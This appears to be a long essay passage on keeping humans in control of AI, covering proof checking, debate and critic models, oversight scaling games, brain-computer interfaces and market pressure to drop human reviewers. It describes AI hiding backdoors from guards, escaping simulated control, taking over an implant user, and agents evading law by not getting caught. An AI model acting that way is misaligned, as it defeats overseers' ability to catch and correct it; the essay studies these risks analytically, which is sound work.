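The main remaining question is whether the theorem in the computer is the one people wanted. For example, a checker would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. That statement is true only because there are no such primes, so it is uninformative. A long theorem could have the same problem if two of its many conditions contradicted each other, and that would be much harder to notice.

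Definitions can cause trouble too. Lean's standard type for counting numbers has no negative numbers, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. This is convenient for programmers, but someone who wrote a theorem about differences without knowing this rule could end up with a correct proof of a different claim than the one they intended.

People can still do this part of the job. A theorem and its definitions may fit on a page or two, even if the proof fills a thousand. The reader needs enough expertise to understand the question properly, but she doesn't need to be able to answer it herself.

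Another problem is that a formal proof may not match the written one. In September 2026 OpenAI announced its best-known result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion, and there is a prize of $1 million for solving it. The model needed roughly 88 hours to find its answer and another 17 to formalise and check it, by OpenAI's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the formal proof, written in Lean, doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

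If so, the Lean code supports the theorem but doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct, and mathematicians learn from a result by reading the paper. They had been trying to follow that argument for weeks, partly because they knew it had passed a computer check.

Checking work may be easier than doing it, but outsiders sometimes can't check because they don't have access to the work. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

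### AI systems that check each other

Most of the work companies want from AI can't be checked by a program the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. No program can confirm that a steel contract is good, because nobody can write down exactly what "good" means. Researchers have therefore tried to make this work easier to check by having AI systems help the checker.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. The method rests on the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose one system defends the cheap steel contract and the other attacks it. The attacker points to clause 14, which waives compensation for late delivery. The defender replies that clause 22 restores it. The manager can settle the argument by reading those two clauses instead of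 all 40 pages.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result that, if both sides in a debate play as well as possible, a judge limited to quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an impossibly long time. But the proof assumes perfect debaters, and a real one may fail to find the flaw in a long argument even when it is on the right side. In 2025, researchers proposed a newer version called prover-estimator debate and worked out conditions under which it remains sound.

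Some experiments are encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker AI judges from 48% to 76%. But those judges lacked information, not ability. Any of the people could have answered the questions after reading the story, whereas the manager has already read the contract and still judges it less well than the agent does.

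A simpler method is to have one AI system criticise another's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to point out errors in code. People working with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone, but they were still useful because they reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

### How success falls as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how well a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Because nobody can test people against generally superhuman AI, they used AI models for both roles. In four games that stand in for oversight, a weaker model acted as the guard and a stronger one tried to defeat it.

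They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If a guard's rating in a game is lower than its opponent's by a gap *D*, its chance of winning is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A gap of 400 points gives about 9%, and one of 800 points gives 1%.

A model's general rating doesn't determine how well it plays a particular game, because some games favour the guard. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated for each game how skill on both sides rises with general ability. They then considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. With the best number of links in the chain, they estimated these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

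| Game | What the guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% looks much better than the others, but it is close to useless because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. The rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

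Adding overseers to the chain helps only in tasks that favour the overseer. If neither side has an advantage at equal ability, a single check across a 400-point gap in ability succeeds about 9% of the time. Splitting the gap into two 200-point checks raises the success rate of each to 24%, but both have to succeed, which happens only about 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and a chain of two about 58%. Designing tasks that favour the overseer therefore matters more than adding overseers.

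In some of the study's games, the overseer's chances can improve when both sides get stronger together. In Debate and Wargames, stronger guards did better, while stronger opponents did hardly any better. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to write a working backdoor but no better at getting it past the guard. A person overseeing the first AI system in the chain doesn't benefit from this, because her own ability isn't improving.

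These numbers shouldn't be read as forecasts. The games are simple, the models were instructed to play their roles, no human acted as an overseer, and the general ratings came from a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. The models are also old by now, though only the difference in their strength matters here.

The study's last calculation is useful whatever the true success rates are. If oversight happens repeatedly and one failure means losing control permanently, the chance of still being in control shrinks with each round. At a 90% success rate, it drops below half after seven rounds, and at 99%, after 69. The step-back argument doesn't assume that every failure is permanent. The manufacturer could survive many bad steel contracts, but a company that expects to recover from failures needs someone to notice them.

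### People as the source of goals

Someone could accept all this evidence and still argue that accuracy was never the main thing people contributed. The directors decide the company's goals, and the agent can't be more accurate than they are about whether to pay 3% extra for steel from a cleaner mill, because the answer depends on what they care about. A comment under *Cyborg Periods* similarly argues that people who provide preferences and feedback would remain a very valuable part of the system even in an AI period.

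The agent may learn to predict those preferences. If it has seen the directors make 200 such choices, it might guess the next one correctly 95% of the time, and asking them would improve the result very little. I think most directors would agree that the agent should still ask, because they also want to be able to change their minds. They are entitled to choose differently this year, and a prediction based on last year's choices can't replace that decision.

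A more serious difficulty is that people can set a goal so general that it leaves nearly every decision to the machine. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some questions in OpenAI's release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at the company had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed the problems itself, and OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked, according to Infobae. If they are right, the human goal may have been little more than to prove something new. The directors could drift the same way, first choosing mills, then only setting a price ceiling, and then only telling the agents to keep the factory supplied. They also learn what is possible partly from the agents' reports, and people rarely set goals that they don't know are possible.

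Setting goals gives people control only if they can tell whether the system has met them. A mathematician who states a theorem in Lean can check whether a proof establishes it, even if she could never have found the proof. A company's directors can check almost as easily whether the AI agents that buy its steel have kept to a price ceiling. The directors can also tell the agents never to buy steel made with forced labour, but somebody may have to visit the mill to find out whether they have obeyed.

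## Whether a closer link between brain and machine would help

The overseers discussed so far have been ordinary people in front of a screen. If an overseer is too slow to follow the agents and judges contracts less well than they do, a company can give her better tools or choose her work more carefully. Some technologists would rather connect her to the machine more directly, through a brain-computer interface (BCI). A BCI reads signals from the brain, or stimulates it, so that a person can exchange information with a computer without using her hands, voice or eyes. For the step-back argument, it matters whether a BCI would help her tell when to intervene, and whether she could still withdraw afterwards.

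### The case for merging

Vitalik Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) argues for a closer link between brain and machine as a way for people to keep their say in the world. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects somebody to build a superintelligence that thinks a thousand times faster than people do, unless a world government becomes powerful enough to stop every small group with a few computers. People working with hand-held tools couldn't compete with such a system. If they want to be more than its pets, he argues, they have to become part of it.

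Buterin's first steps are mundane, such as having an artist and an AI system take turns improving a drawing, where today's image generators take one instruction and do the rest. Brain-computer interfaces would come next, shortening the feedback loop between person and machine "from seconds to milliseconds" and making it easier to ask a computer for facts or have it carry out a plan. Later steps include biological improvements to the brain and eventually uploading minds to computers. He also sees a safety benefit, because people who give feedback at every step have less reason to hand the high-level planning to AI.

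Elon Musk has made a similar case for Neuralink, the implant company he co-founded in 2016. In conversations with the blogger Tim Urban in 2017, he complained that typing with thumbs on a phone is a very slow way to get thoughts out. He imagined AI as a third layer of the mind, on top of the parts that handle drives and reasoning. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav quotes his description of that layer: "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you." At a Neuralink presentation in 2019, Musk argued that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a fast enough link would let them come along.

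The newest large venture is Merge Labs, whose co-founders include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs plans to combine biology, devices and AI that can work out what a person intends from weak, noisy signals. It has raised about $250 million, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman*, but is still doing early research. Its published aims are broader and vaguer than Buterin's. The version on Live Forever Club's *Merge Labs* page mentions creating things "alongside advanced AI" but not supervising it.

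### Three things an implant could improve

"Merging" covers at least three possible improvements. An implant could get information into a person faster, get her commands out faster, or improve the thinking in between.

Suppose the purchasing manager spends an hour on a steel contract, with 20 minutes of reading, 39 minutes of thinking and one minute of typing her answer. An implant that doubled her reading speed and sent her answer instantly would save 11 minutes. With the agent's 5.4 minutes of work, the contract would then take about 54 minutes instead of 65. A rival with no reviewer would still be about ten times as fast, compared with 12 times without the implant. Amdahl's law applies here too, because the thinking that the implant doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. Doubling only the speed of her thinking would save 19.5 minutes, more than the implant would.

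The millisecond link Buterin describes would help someone who already knows what to do and is only waiting for her hands. But Knight Capital's staff lost 45 minutes because they couldn't find the fault, and sending a command by thought would have saved them only a second or two at the end.

### What implants do today

Most progress so far has been in getting commands out of the brain, for people who can't speak or move. The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (MIT, 2026) describes a 2023 trial at Stanford in which electrodes in the brain picked up a patient's attempts to speak. Software turned them into text at 62 words a minute, with 23.8% of the words wrong. Other communication aids for people with severe speech disorders mostly manage 10 to 15 words a minute.

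Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reduced the error rate. They reported in *The New England Journal of Medicine* (2024) that a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, had used their brain implant for more than eight months with 2.5% of words wrong.

| Where the electrodes sit | People in the trial | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
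| In the brain (Stanford, 2023) | 1 | 62 | 23.8% |
| On its surface (UC San Francisco, 2023) | 1 | 78 | about 25% |
| In the brain (UC Davis, 2024) | 1 | about 32 | 2.5% |
| In a blood vessel (the Stentrode) | 6 | 3–4 | no comparable figure |

The figure for the Stentrode's speed comes from a competitor, Matt Angle, whose *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* argues for the kind of implant that his company, Paradromics, makes. Surgeons can insert a Stentrode without opening the skull, a large advantage that his comparison of speeds leaves out.

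Neuralink has more users than the other newer companies, and reported 21 people in its trials in January 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration allowed its first human trial in 2023, but that permission does not cover selling the implant. In the first patient, many of the electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks, and the company had to adjust its software to recover the lost performance.

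These results are very valuable for people who have lost their speech, but a healthy manager would gain nothing from them. Ordinary speech runs at 150 to 200 words a minute, so she could already talk to her computer at least twice as fast as the quickest of these patients. The speech implants also read mainly from brain areas that control movement. They restore speech by picking up what a person is trying to say but can't.

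Getting information into the brain is further behind. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which electrical stimulation gave a user a sense of touch and improved his control of a robotic arm. That is far from conveying the contents of a contract. None of the trials in the table tried to improve anyone's judgment.

Company figures for bandwidth can make the technology sound more advanced than it is. Angle reports that his company's device has carried more than 200 bits a second from the hearing area of a sheep's brain. Jiang separates three quantities that people often confuse: how much signal a device can record, how much of it software can decode, and how much a person can use or confirm as her own. The sheep figure measures the second, since the sheep wasn't trying to communicate.

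### Ten bits a second

People may already have a limit on the third quantity. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so ten bits single out one possibility among 1,024. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist can produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

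A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. Words average five characters, so that is ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information; a reader who has seen "predictab" can usually guess the rest. Fast typing therefore conveys about ten bits a second.

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Zheng and Meister leave out how hard the typist hits each key, because it makes no difference to the text.

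Slow fingers can't be the whole explanation, because tasks that depend on looking and remembering give similar rates. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without seeing it. Picking out one arrangement of the cube takes about 65 bits, and one record-holder inspected it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Someone who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. The eyes and other senses gather something like a billion bits a second.

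Ten bits a second is a round number for a wide range of rates. Zheng and Meister's table lists about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. All of these are tiny compared with what the senses take in.

Scientists disagree about what the findings mean for implants. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, and that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

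Zheng and Meister doubt that most patients need fast implants, since a paralysed person who can speak could steer a robotic exoskeleton with a few spoken commands and no surgery. In *The Speed of Human Thought*, Angle replies that people want to move an arm rather than give it commands. He calculates that just describing the posture of 14 joints takes about 465 bits a second, and argues that the experience of moving is part of what patients have lost. Although Angle sells implants, his point about patients is a good one, but it is less relevant to someone who reviews contracts.

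Jiang's objection matters more for her. All these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain that a device might one day tap. Nobody knows how fast such a stream would be. Jiang suspects it isn't orders of magnitude faster, because the brain evolved to control a body at the body's pace, but this is a plausibility argument that an experiment could overturn.

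Even if the limit is real, the manager could still send orders fast enough. Refusing a contract takes one bit, so at 10 bits a second she could send a yes or no for all 500 of the day's actions in 50 seconds, but she would have difficulty knowing which answer to send.

### Reading faster than a person can

How much a manager can know about an AI purchasing agent's work depends on how much she can take in. Suppose the agent writes 100 tokens a second. Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process, and each averages about three-quarters of an English word, so the agent writes about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. Adults read about 238 words a minute. The agent writes about 19 times as fast as the manager reads, so she can read about 5% of its output.

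An implant that doubled her intake would raise this to about 11%. With 16 agents running, she would go from a third of 1% to two-thirds of 1%. Even doubling her intake would be remarkable. Zheng and Meister put reading at 28 to 45 bits a second, so she would be taking in 56 to 90, faster than anything in their table.

She doesn't need to read everything. Much of what an agent writes is of no interest to anyone, and she might learn more from a good sample or summary than from the extra reading. That is a reason to work on choosing what she sees, which doesn't require surgery.

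### The bird in the aeroplane

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, called merging with AI a "false hope". He thought dangerous AI might well arrive within five or ten years and that brain-computer interfaces would take longer. He also doubted that a human-AI hybrid could compete with AI alone, even if it arrived on time. Someone who wanted to cross the Atlantic as fast as possible wouldn't build an aeroplane around a bird, because the bird would only slow it down. The competition that pushes people to adopt AI would then push them to drop the human part. To prevent this, governments would have to ban AI that works without a person, which Wiblin called "a heavy lift".

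Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify and intelligence isn't. Much success depends on political games, which humans evolved to play against each other. AI developers also already build on human intelligence, by training their systems on text and video that people made. This is a reasonable argument that people have something to contribute for now, and an implant might prolong the cyborg period. But training on human work doesn't require a human in the finished system. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually select against human qualities, including consciousness. Earlier in the interview, he had said that in a competitive world, the side that hands its decisions entirely to the machines would win. If so, the competitive pressure that leads people to merge with machines would also be a reason not to stay merged.

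Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use an analogy about timing in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book on the subject. They compare augmented people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T Ford. A cyborg horse that keeps up with a racing car is possible in principle, they say, but cars would come first even if the horse-builders had started 20 years earlier.

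They argue more specifically that existing interfaces are hard to beat. A screen already delivers words to a part of the brain that is very good at absorbing them. To do better, an implant would have to connect new information to a person's existing beliefs and skills, and scientists are far from understanding the format in which the brain stores them. If scientists began to understand it, AI developers might use the discovery before doctors had finished work on the implant.

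The record so far favours Yudkowsky and Soares, although the horse analogy alone is not evidence about timing. The speech trials in the table had one participant each, and every new version of an implant requires surgery and months of follow-up, whereas the length of task that AI models can finish has been doubling every few months. niplav makes the general point that if an implant makes a supervisor twice as effective, the advantage disappears once the AI becomes twice as capable.

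The horse analogy falls short because a supervisor isn't in a race. Someone checking a proof with Lean doesn't have to keep up with the system that found it. So the analogy counts strongly against Buterin's hope that people could match superintelligence, but less against the idea that a closer link could modestly improve how well they oversee it.

### Whose idea was it?

A manager can distrust a dashboard because it is separate from her. As Musk describes it, a closer link would remove that separation. Urban says that when a person's AI layer solves a problem, she will think "I got it", just as she says that she is hungry, not that part of her brain is. If the agent's view that a contract is fine feels to the manager like her own hunch, she has no obvious reason to check it. Automation bias would then be very hard to notice, let alone correct.

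A milder version of the problem affects devices that only read the brain, because software has to guess what the signals leave out. At one bit per character, speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12.5 bits a second. A device that delivers one bit a second supplies 8% of that, and a language model has to fill in the rest. Angle compares the result to choosing a greeting card instead of writing a letter. The manager might mean to accept a contract only if the mill restores compensation for late delivery, but the model, which has seen her accept 200 contracts, might write an unconditional acceptance.

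Jiang's remedy is to count a decoded word as the user's own only once she has recognised and authorised it, since people often prepare words and actions that they then decide against. This protects her, but each confirmation takes time and attention, so the safest devices lose part of the speed they were meant to provide.

Devices that stimulate the brain carry a greater risk. Doctors already treat Parkinson's disease with adaptive stimulation, which adjusts to the patient's brain activity, and researchers are trying it for depression. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that a controller that keeps learning could drift unnoticed from the behaviour its makers tested, and that neither patient nor doctor may be able to see why it delivered a particular stimulation. An intruder could also alter the settings, which is known as "brainjacking". niplav adds that an AI system with goals of its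 own could use such access to take control of the person, and would have a reason to get rid of her if she could still override it, so merging would be safe only with AI that was already safe.

Restricting implants to reading from the brain would remove the most direct of these dangers. But information would still reach the manager through a screen, so she would get only two of the three improvements.

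### Disconnecting

If the manager wants to stop using a device that only reads her brain, switching it off may be as simple as turning off a phone. But she could have come to rely on it far more than on a phone.

In 2010 an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, Rita Leggett, received an experimental implant that warned her of coming seizures. It only read her brain activity. Leggett came to feel that the device was part of her, as Jessica Hamzelou reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2023. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she tried unsuccessfully to buy the implant, and surgeons removed it against her wishes. When Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, more than 350 people were left with obsolete hardware in their eyes, according to a 2022 investigation in *IEEE Spectrum*.

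The patients in both cases had much more to lose than a purchasing manager would, so the cases don't show how a healthy person would feel about giving up an implant. They do show that an implant can stop working or be removed because of its maker's finances, whatever its user wants. In the step-back argument, Leggett's attachment bears on premise 3, about what people lose by stopping, and the rest bears on premise 4, about who has the power to decide.

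Merging also creates a problem that a dashboard doesn't, because the AI layer helps the manager think about whether to disconnect. If it has been steering her, it will presumably steer this decision too. She could guard against that by spending one week a month with the device off and comparing her judgments, or by letting someone without an implant decide. Either safeguard works only if the unaided person can still judge, and an implant that took over her memory or arithmetic would weaken that ability.

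Buterin acknowledges that people worry about such steps because they are irreversible and could give the powerful a further advantage. He would like an open-source movement focused on security to lead the work instead of closed companies. He also argues that the same dangers are worse with superintelligent AI that acts independently of people. That may be true, but while it gives people a reason to prefer merging to being left behind, it doesn't give them a way to reverse it.

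### Modest gains, and more time

BCIs could still be useful. Jiang expects large gains at first, because a device can bypass damaged nerves and reduce the effort of each command, and then diminishing returns as the user's speed of deciding becomes the limit. Those early gains could let people who can't move or speak take part in the loop when they otherwise couldn't. A healthy supervisor would benefit from quicker access to facts or a better working memory, but nobody has yet demonstrated either with an implant.

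Buterin also makes a political argument. People who warn about AI mostly tell developers to stop, while he would give them something else to build. An industry with billions of dollars behind it would then have its own reasons to oppose AI that works without people. This is a guess about how investors and engineers would behave, but a sensible one, and it could be right even if implants never matched superintelligence.

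Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to enhance human intelligence, alongside a halt to AI research, in the hope that smarter people could find a way out of the danger. A halt would change niplav's arithmetic, because a supervisor who became twice as effective would keep that gain if the AI stopped improving. But AI developers would get implants as well, and niplav points out that intelligence without more wisdom could speed up the dangerous work as much as the protective work.

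For enhancement to catch up with AI, governments and companies would first have to hold AI back for years, perhaps decades, while their rivals were tempted to go ahead. If people could do that, they would already have much of the control that the implants were supposed to give them.

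## Competitive pressure to remove people from decisions

Premise 2 of the step-back argument is that firms that keep people in their decisions survive competition from rivals that remove them. Those rivals are about 12 times as fast in the steel example, but a firm that keeps its reviewer can still do well if she prevents enough expensive mistakes. However, a firm often doesn't pay the full cost of its mistakes, which lowers the reviewer's value to the firm.

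### Tools that advise and agents that act

One way to keep people in decisions is to build AI that can't act without them. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), his assessment of a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI. The charity assumed that advanced AI would pursue a goal, which its designers would have to get exactly right. Karnofsky gave that plan more than a 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 experts had checked the design. He preferred AI that works like Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but leaves the driving to him.

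A *tool*, in Karnofsky's sense, calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data it has, and explains the result to a person. An *agent* does the same calculation and then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave the second to people. A purchasing tool would rank the mills' offers, and the manager would place the order. Karnofsky expected most advanced AI to work like this, because nearly all software already did.

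Some people had told Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before other teams did. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed", and that the remedy was security measures to stop them. That description may fit a reckless programmer, but a company that lets software place its steel orders to save two days doesn't look reckless. Karnofsky himself wrote that if a tool needed more data, its developers could let it skip particular human checks once those steps clearly worked as intended. Each skipped check might be reasonable, but the tool would gradually become an agent.

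Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He argued that a tool AI would also be hard to build and that developers wouldn't obviously choose one, according to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a discussion of the dispute written 11 years later.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argues that agents are worth more money than tools and also become more intelligent. His economic argument follows from Amdahl's law. The faster AI gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person, even if the agent that replaces her does worse in most ways. Customers also want results more than advice. Someone who opens Google Maps, for example, wants to get somewhere and would be happy not to drive.

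The argument that agents are more intelligent than tools is less obvious. Karnofsky's tool works with the data it already has, but an agent can get more. Suppose a purchasing system can't tell which of two mills will be cheaper in March. An agent can ask both for quotes and know by the afternoon, while a tool can only report that it is unsure. Control over data collection helps medical researchers in a similar way, since a trial designed to stop as soon as the answer is clear may need far fewer patients. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent can always limit itself to giving advice.

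The proof is about ability, not safety. A person could also pass the tool's questions on to the mills, and the tool would get the same information, only later. The argument therefore depends again on how much the delay matters.

In the later discussion, one commenter credited Karnofsky with roughly foreseeing generative AI, but judged that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because companies were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could. Events since then support that judgment. The kind of agents Gwern expected now negotiate Maersk's freight contracts, and some OpenAI researchers run 16 of them at a time.

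### What spreads, whatever anyone intends

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that people could lose control in this way even if few of them wanted to. He points out that natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents can meet all three conditions, because companies build many different ones, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever sells.

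In his illustrative story, people at first check an AI's work carefully. After months or years without a correction, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". Companies and countries that keep the checks lose out to those that don't.

Suppose firms that keep reviewers have 90% of a market and grow by 3% a year, while firms without reviewers have 10% and grow by 8%. The second group would overtake the first after about 46 years, even if no firm changed its policy. If the second group grew by 23% a year instead, it would take about 12 years. Real markets can move faster, because firms copy successful rivals.

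Hendrycks also argues that an agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will tend to do better and spread. He calls traits like the second agent's "selfish", without implying that the agent intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, even counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to understand, because people then have less control.

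However, selection can also favour safety where safety is rewarded. Hendrycks gives the example of Internet Explorer, which people stopped using, despite the advantage of Microsoft's monopoly, after it got a reputation for being slow, unstable and vulnerable to attack. Users could see many of those faults themselves, but a manufacturer's customers can't easily see whether anyone reads its steel contracts, so they can't reward it for having a reviewer. Hendrycks also accepts that coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on, though he thinks such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

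### When a firm removes its reviewer

A simple model shows when a firm would gain from removing its reviewer. Suppose this saves the firm *S* dollars a year but adds a chance *p* of an accident that costs everyone together *L* dollars. The firm bears a share *a* of that loss, and other people bear the rest. If it cares only about its own expected profit, it removes the reviewer when:

*S* > *a* × *p* × *L*

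Society gains only if *S* is greater than *p* × *L*. The two conditions differ whenever someone other than the firm would bear part of the loss from the accident.

Suppose a firm saves $100,000 a year by removing the reviewer, but doing so adds a 1% chance each year of a $50 million loss. The firm would bear a tenth of that loss.

| Who | Saving | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | $100,000 | $50,000 | Gains $50,000 |
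| Everyone else | $0 | $450,000 | Loses $450,000 |
| Society as a whole | $100,000 | $500,000 | Loses $400,000 |

The directors could make this decision with accurate figures and no ill will, just by leaving out the $450,000, which would fall on people such as drivers on a bridge built with bad steel.

Experience probably wouldn't correct them. At 1% a year, the firm has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without the extra accident, and about a 50% chance of getting through 69. Until the accident happens, the firm's accounts show only the saving, and its rivals see that it dismissed its reviewer and did well.

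Removing the reviewer can also be the right choice. If better agents reduced the added risk to 0.1% a year, the expected loss would be $50,000 and society would gain from the change. Semafor cites a 2017 RAND Corporation report that found that releasing self-driving cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers, instead of waiting for perfect ones, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

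### Changing who pays

In the example, the firm would keep its reviewer if it had to bear more than a fifth of the loss. Under full liability, removing her would cost the firm an average of $400,000 a year, the same as it costs society.

But a firm can't pay more than it has. If this one is worth $8 million, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $80,000, which is still less than the saving. Victims also have to prove what caused the accident. If they could prove it only one time in six, even a rich firm with full liability would face an expected loss of about $83,000 and would remove the reviewer.

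Compulsory insurance could solve the first problem. If an insurer covered the whole loss and could check whether the firm had a competent reviewer, it would charge the firm at least $500,000 a year more for not having one. The firm wouldn't pay that to save $100,000. But if the insurer couldn't check and charged every firm the same, insurance would make things worse. The firm would bear none of the loss instead of a tenth, so its gain from removing the reviewer would rise from $50,000 to $100,000.

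A government could instead require a reviewer by law. The expected penalty would have to exceed the firm's $50,000 gain, so if inspectors caught one offender in ten each year, the fine would have to be more than $500,000. The inspectors would also have to check that the reviewer read the contracts.

Competition makes the problem harder, because a firm that removes its reviewer can also take business from rivals. This raises its profit but doesn't benefit society, since the rivals lose what the firm gains. Suppose two firms are both fully liable for accidents. If only one keeps its reviewer, the other works faster and takes $500,000 a year in profit from it. The table gives one firm's expected result, relative to what it would be if both kept their reviewers.

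| | Rival keeps its reviewer | Rival removes its reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its reviewer | $0 | −$500,000 |
| Firm removes its reviewer | +$100,000 | −$400,000 |

The firm is $100,000 better off removing its reviewer, whatever its rival does. The rival is in the same position, so both remove their reviewers and each ends up $400,000 worse off than if neither had. Liability would be enough to prevent this if removing a reviewer shifted less than $400,000 in profit from one firm to the other. Otherwise they need a rule that binds both, and a careful firm has a good business reason to ask for one.

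A rule in one country may bind only one of the two firms. The other stays faster and takes the business, and the first may move its purchasing department abroad. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the rule to everyone who sells in their country, as the EU's AI Act does for AI systems. But a rule covering AI systems sold or used in Europe may not cover a foreign manufacturer that uses unsupervised agents to buy its steel and sells Europeans only the finished machine.

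Governments face the same temptation as firms. If 85% of the harm from an accident would fall on foreigners, a country gets the whole $100,000 saving and bears only $75,000 of the expected loss, so it gains by having no such law. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a long-standing body of research on this "race to the bottom", in which each side rushes to deploy a risky technology because it expects that a competitor will otherwise go first and benefit. The draft paper argues that researchers know less about what affects how severe these races are, such as how much performance a country gives up for safety and whether it is ahead or behind.

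### The case that poorly controlled AI is bad business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world about as fast as electricity did. They also think companies will often have good commercial reasons to keep it under control, because an agent that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product even if it is fast.

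According to a summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), markets can reward safety in aviation and self-driving cars because people can tell which company caused the harm and the law holds that company liable. The essay doesn't claim that markets reward safety everywhere. Social media lacks those conditions, and markets there don't reward safety in the same way. In the model's terms, *a* is high for airlines and low for social media companies.

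The history of self-driving cars supports their case fairly well. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, two years after one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024, after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. Waymo, Google's sister company, moved more slowly and became the market leader in the United States. Semafor attributes the slow commercial rollout to Google's understanding of the risk. But Waymo's cars have no driver, so the market seems to have rewarded the company that removed the driver most carefully. That is good news about safety, but it doesn't support premise 2.

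Their second argument is that adoption is slow. Narayanan's slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, list the obstacles to using a new ability, including unreliability, safety requirements, law and the need to reorganise companies. Factories also had to reorganise before they benefited much from electricity. When about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

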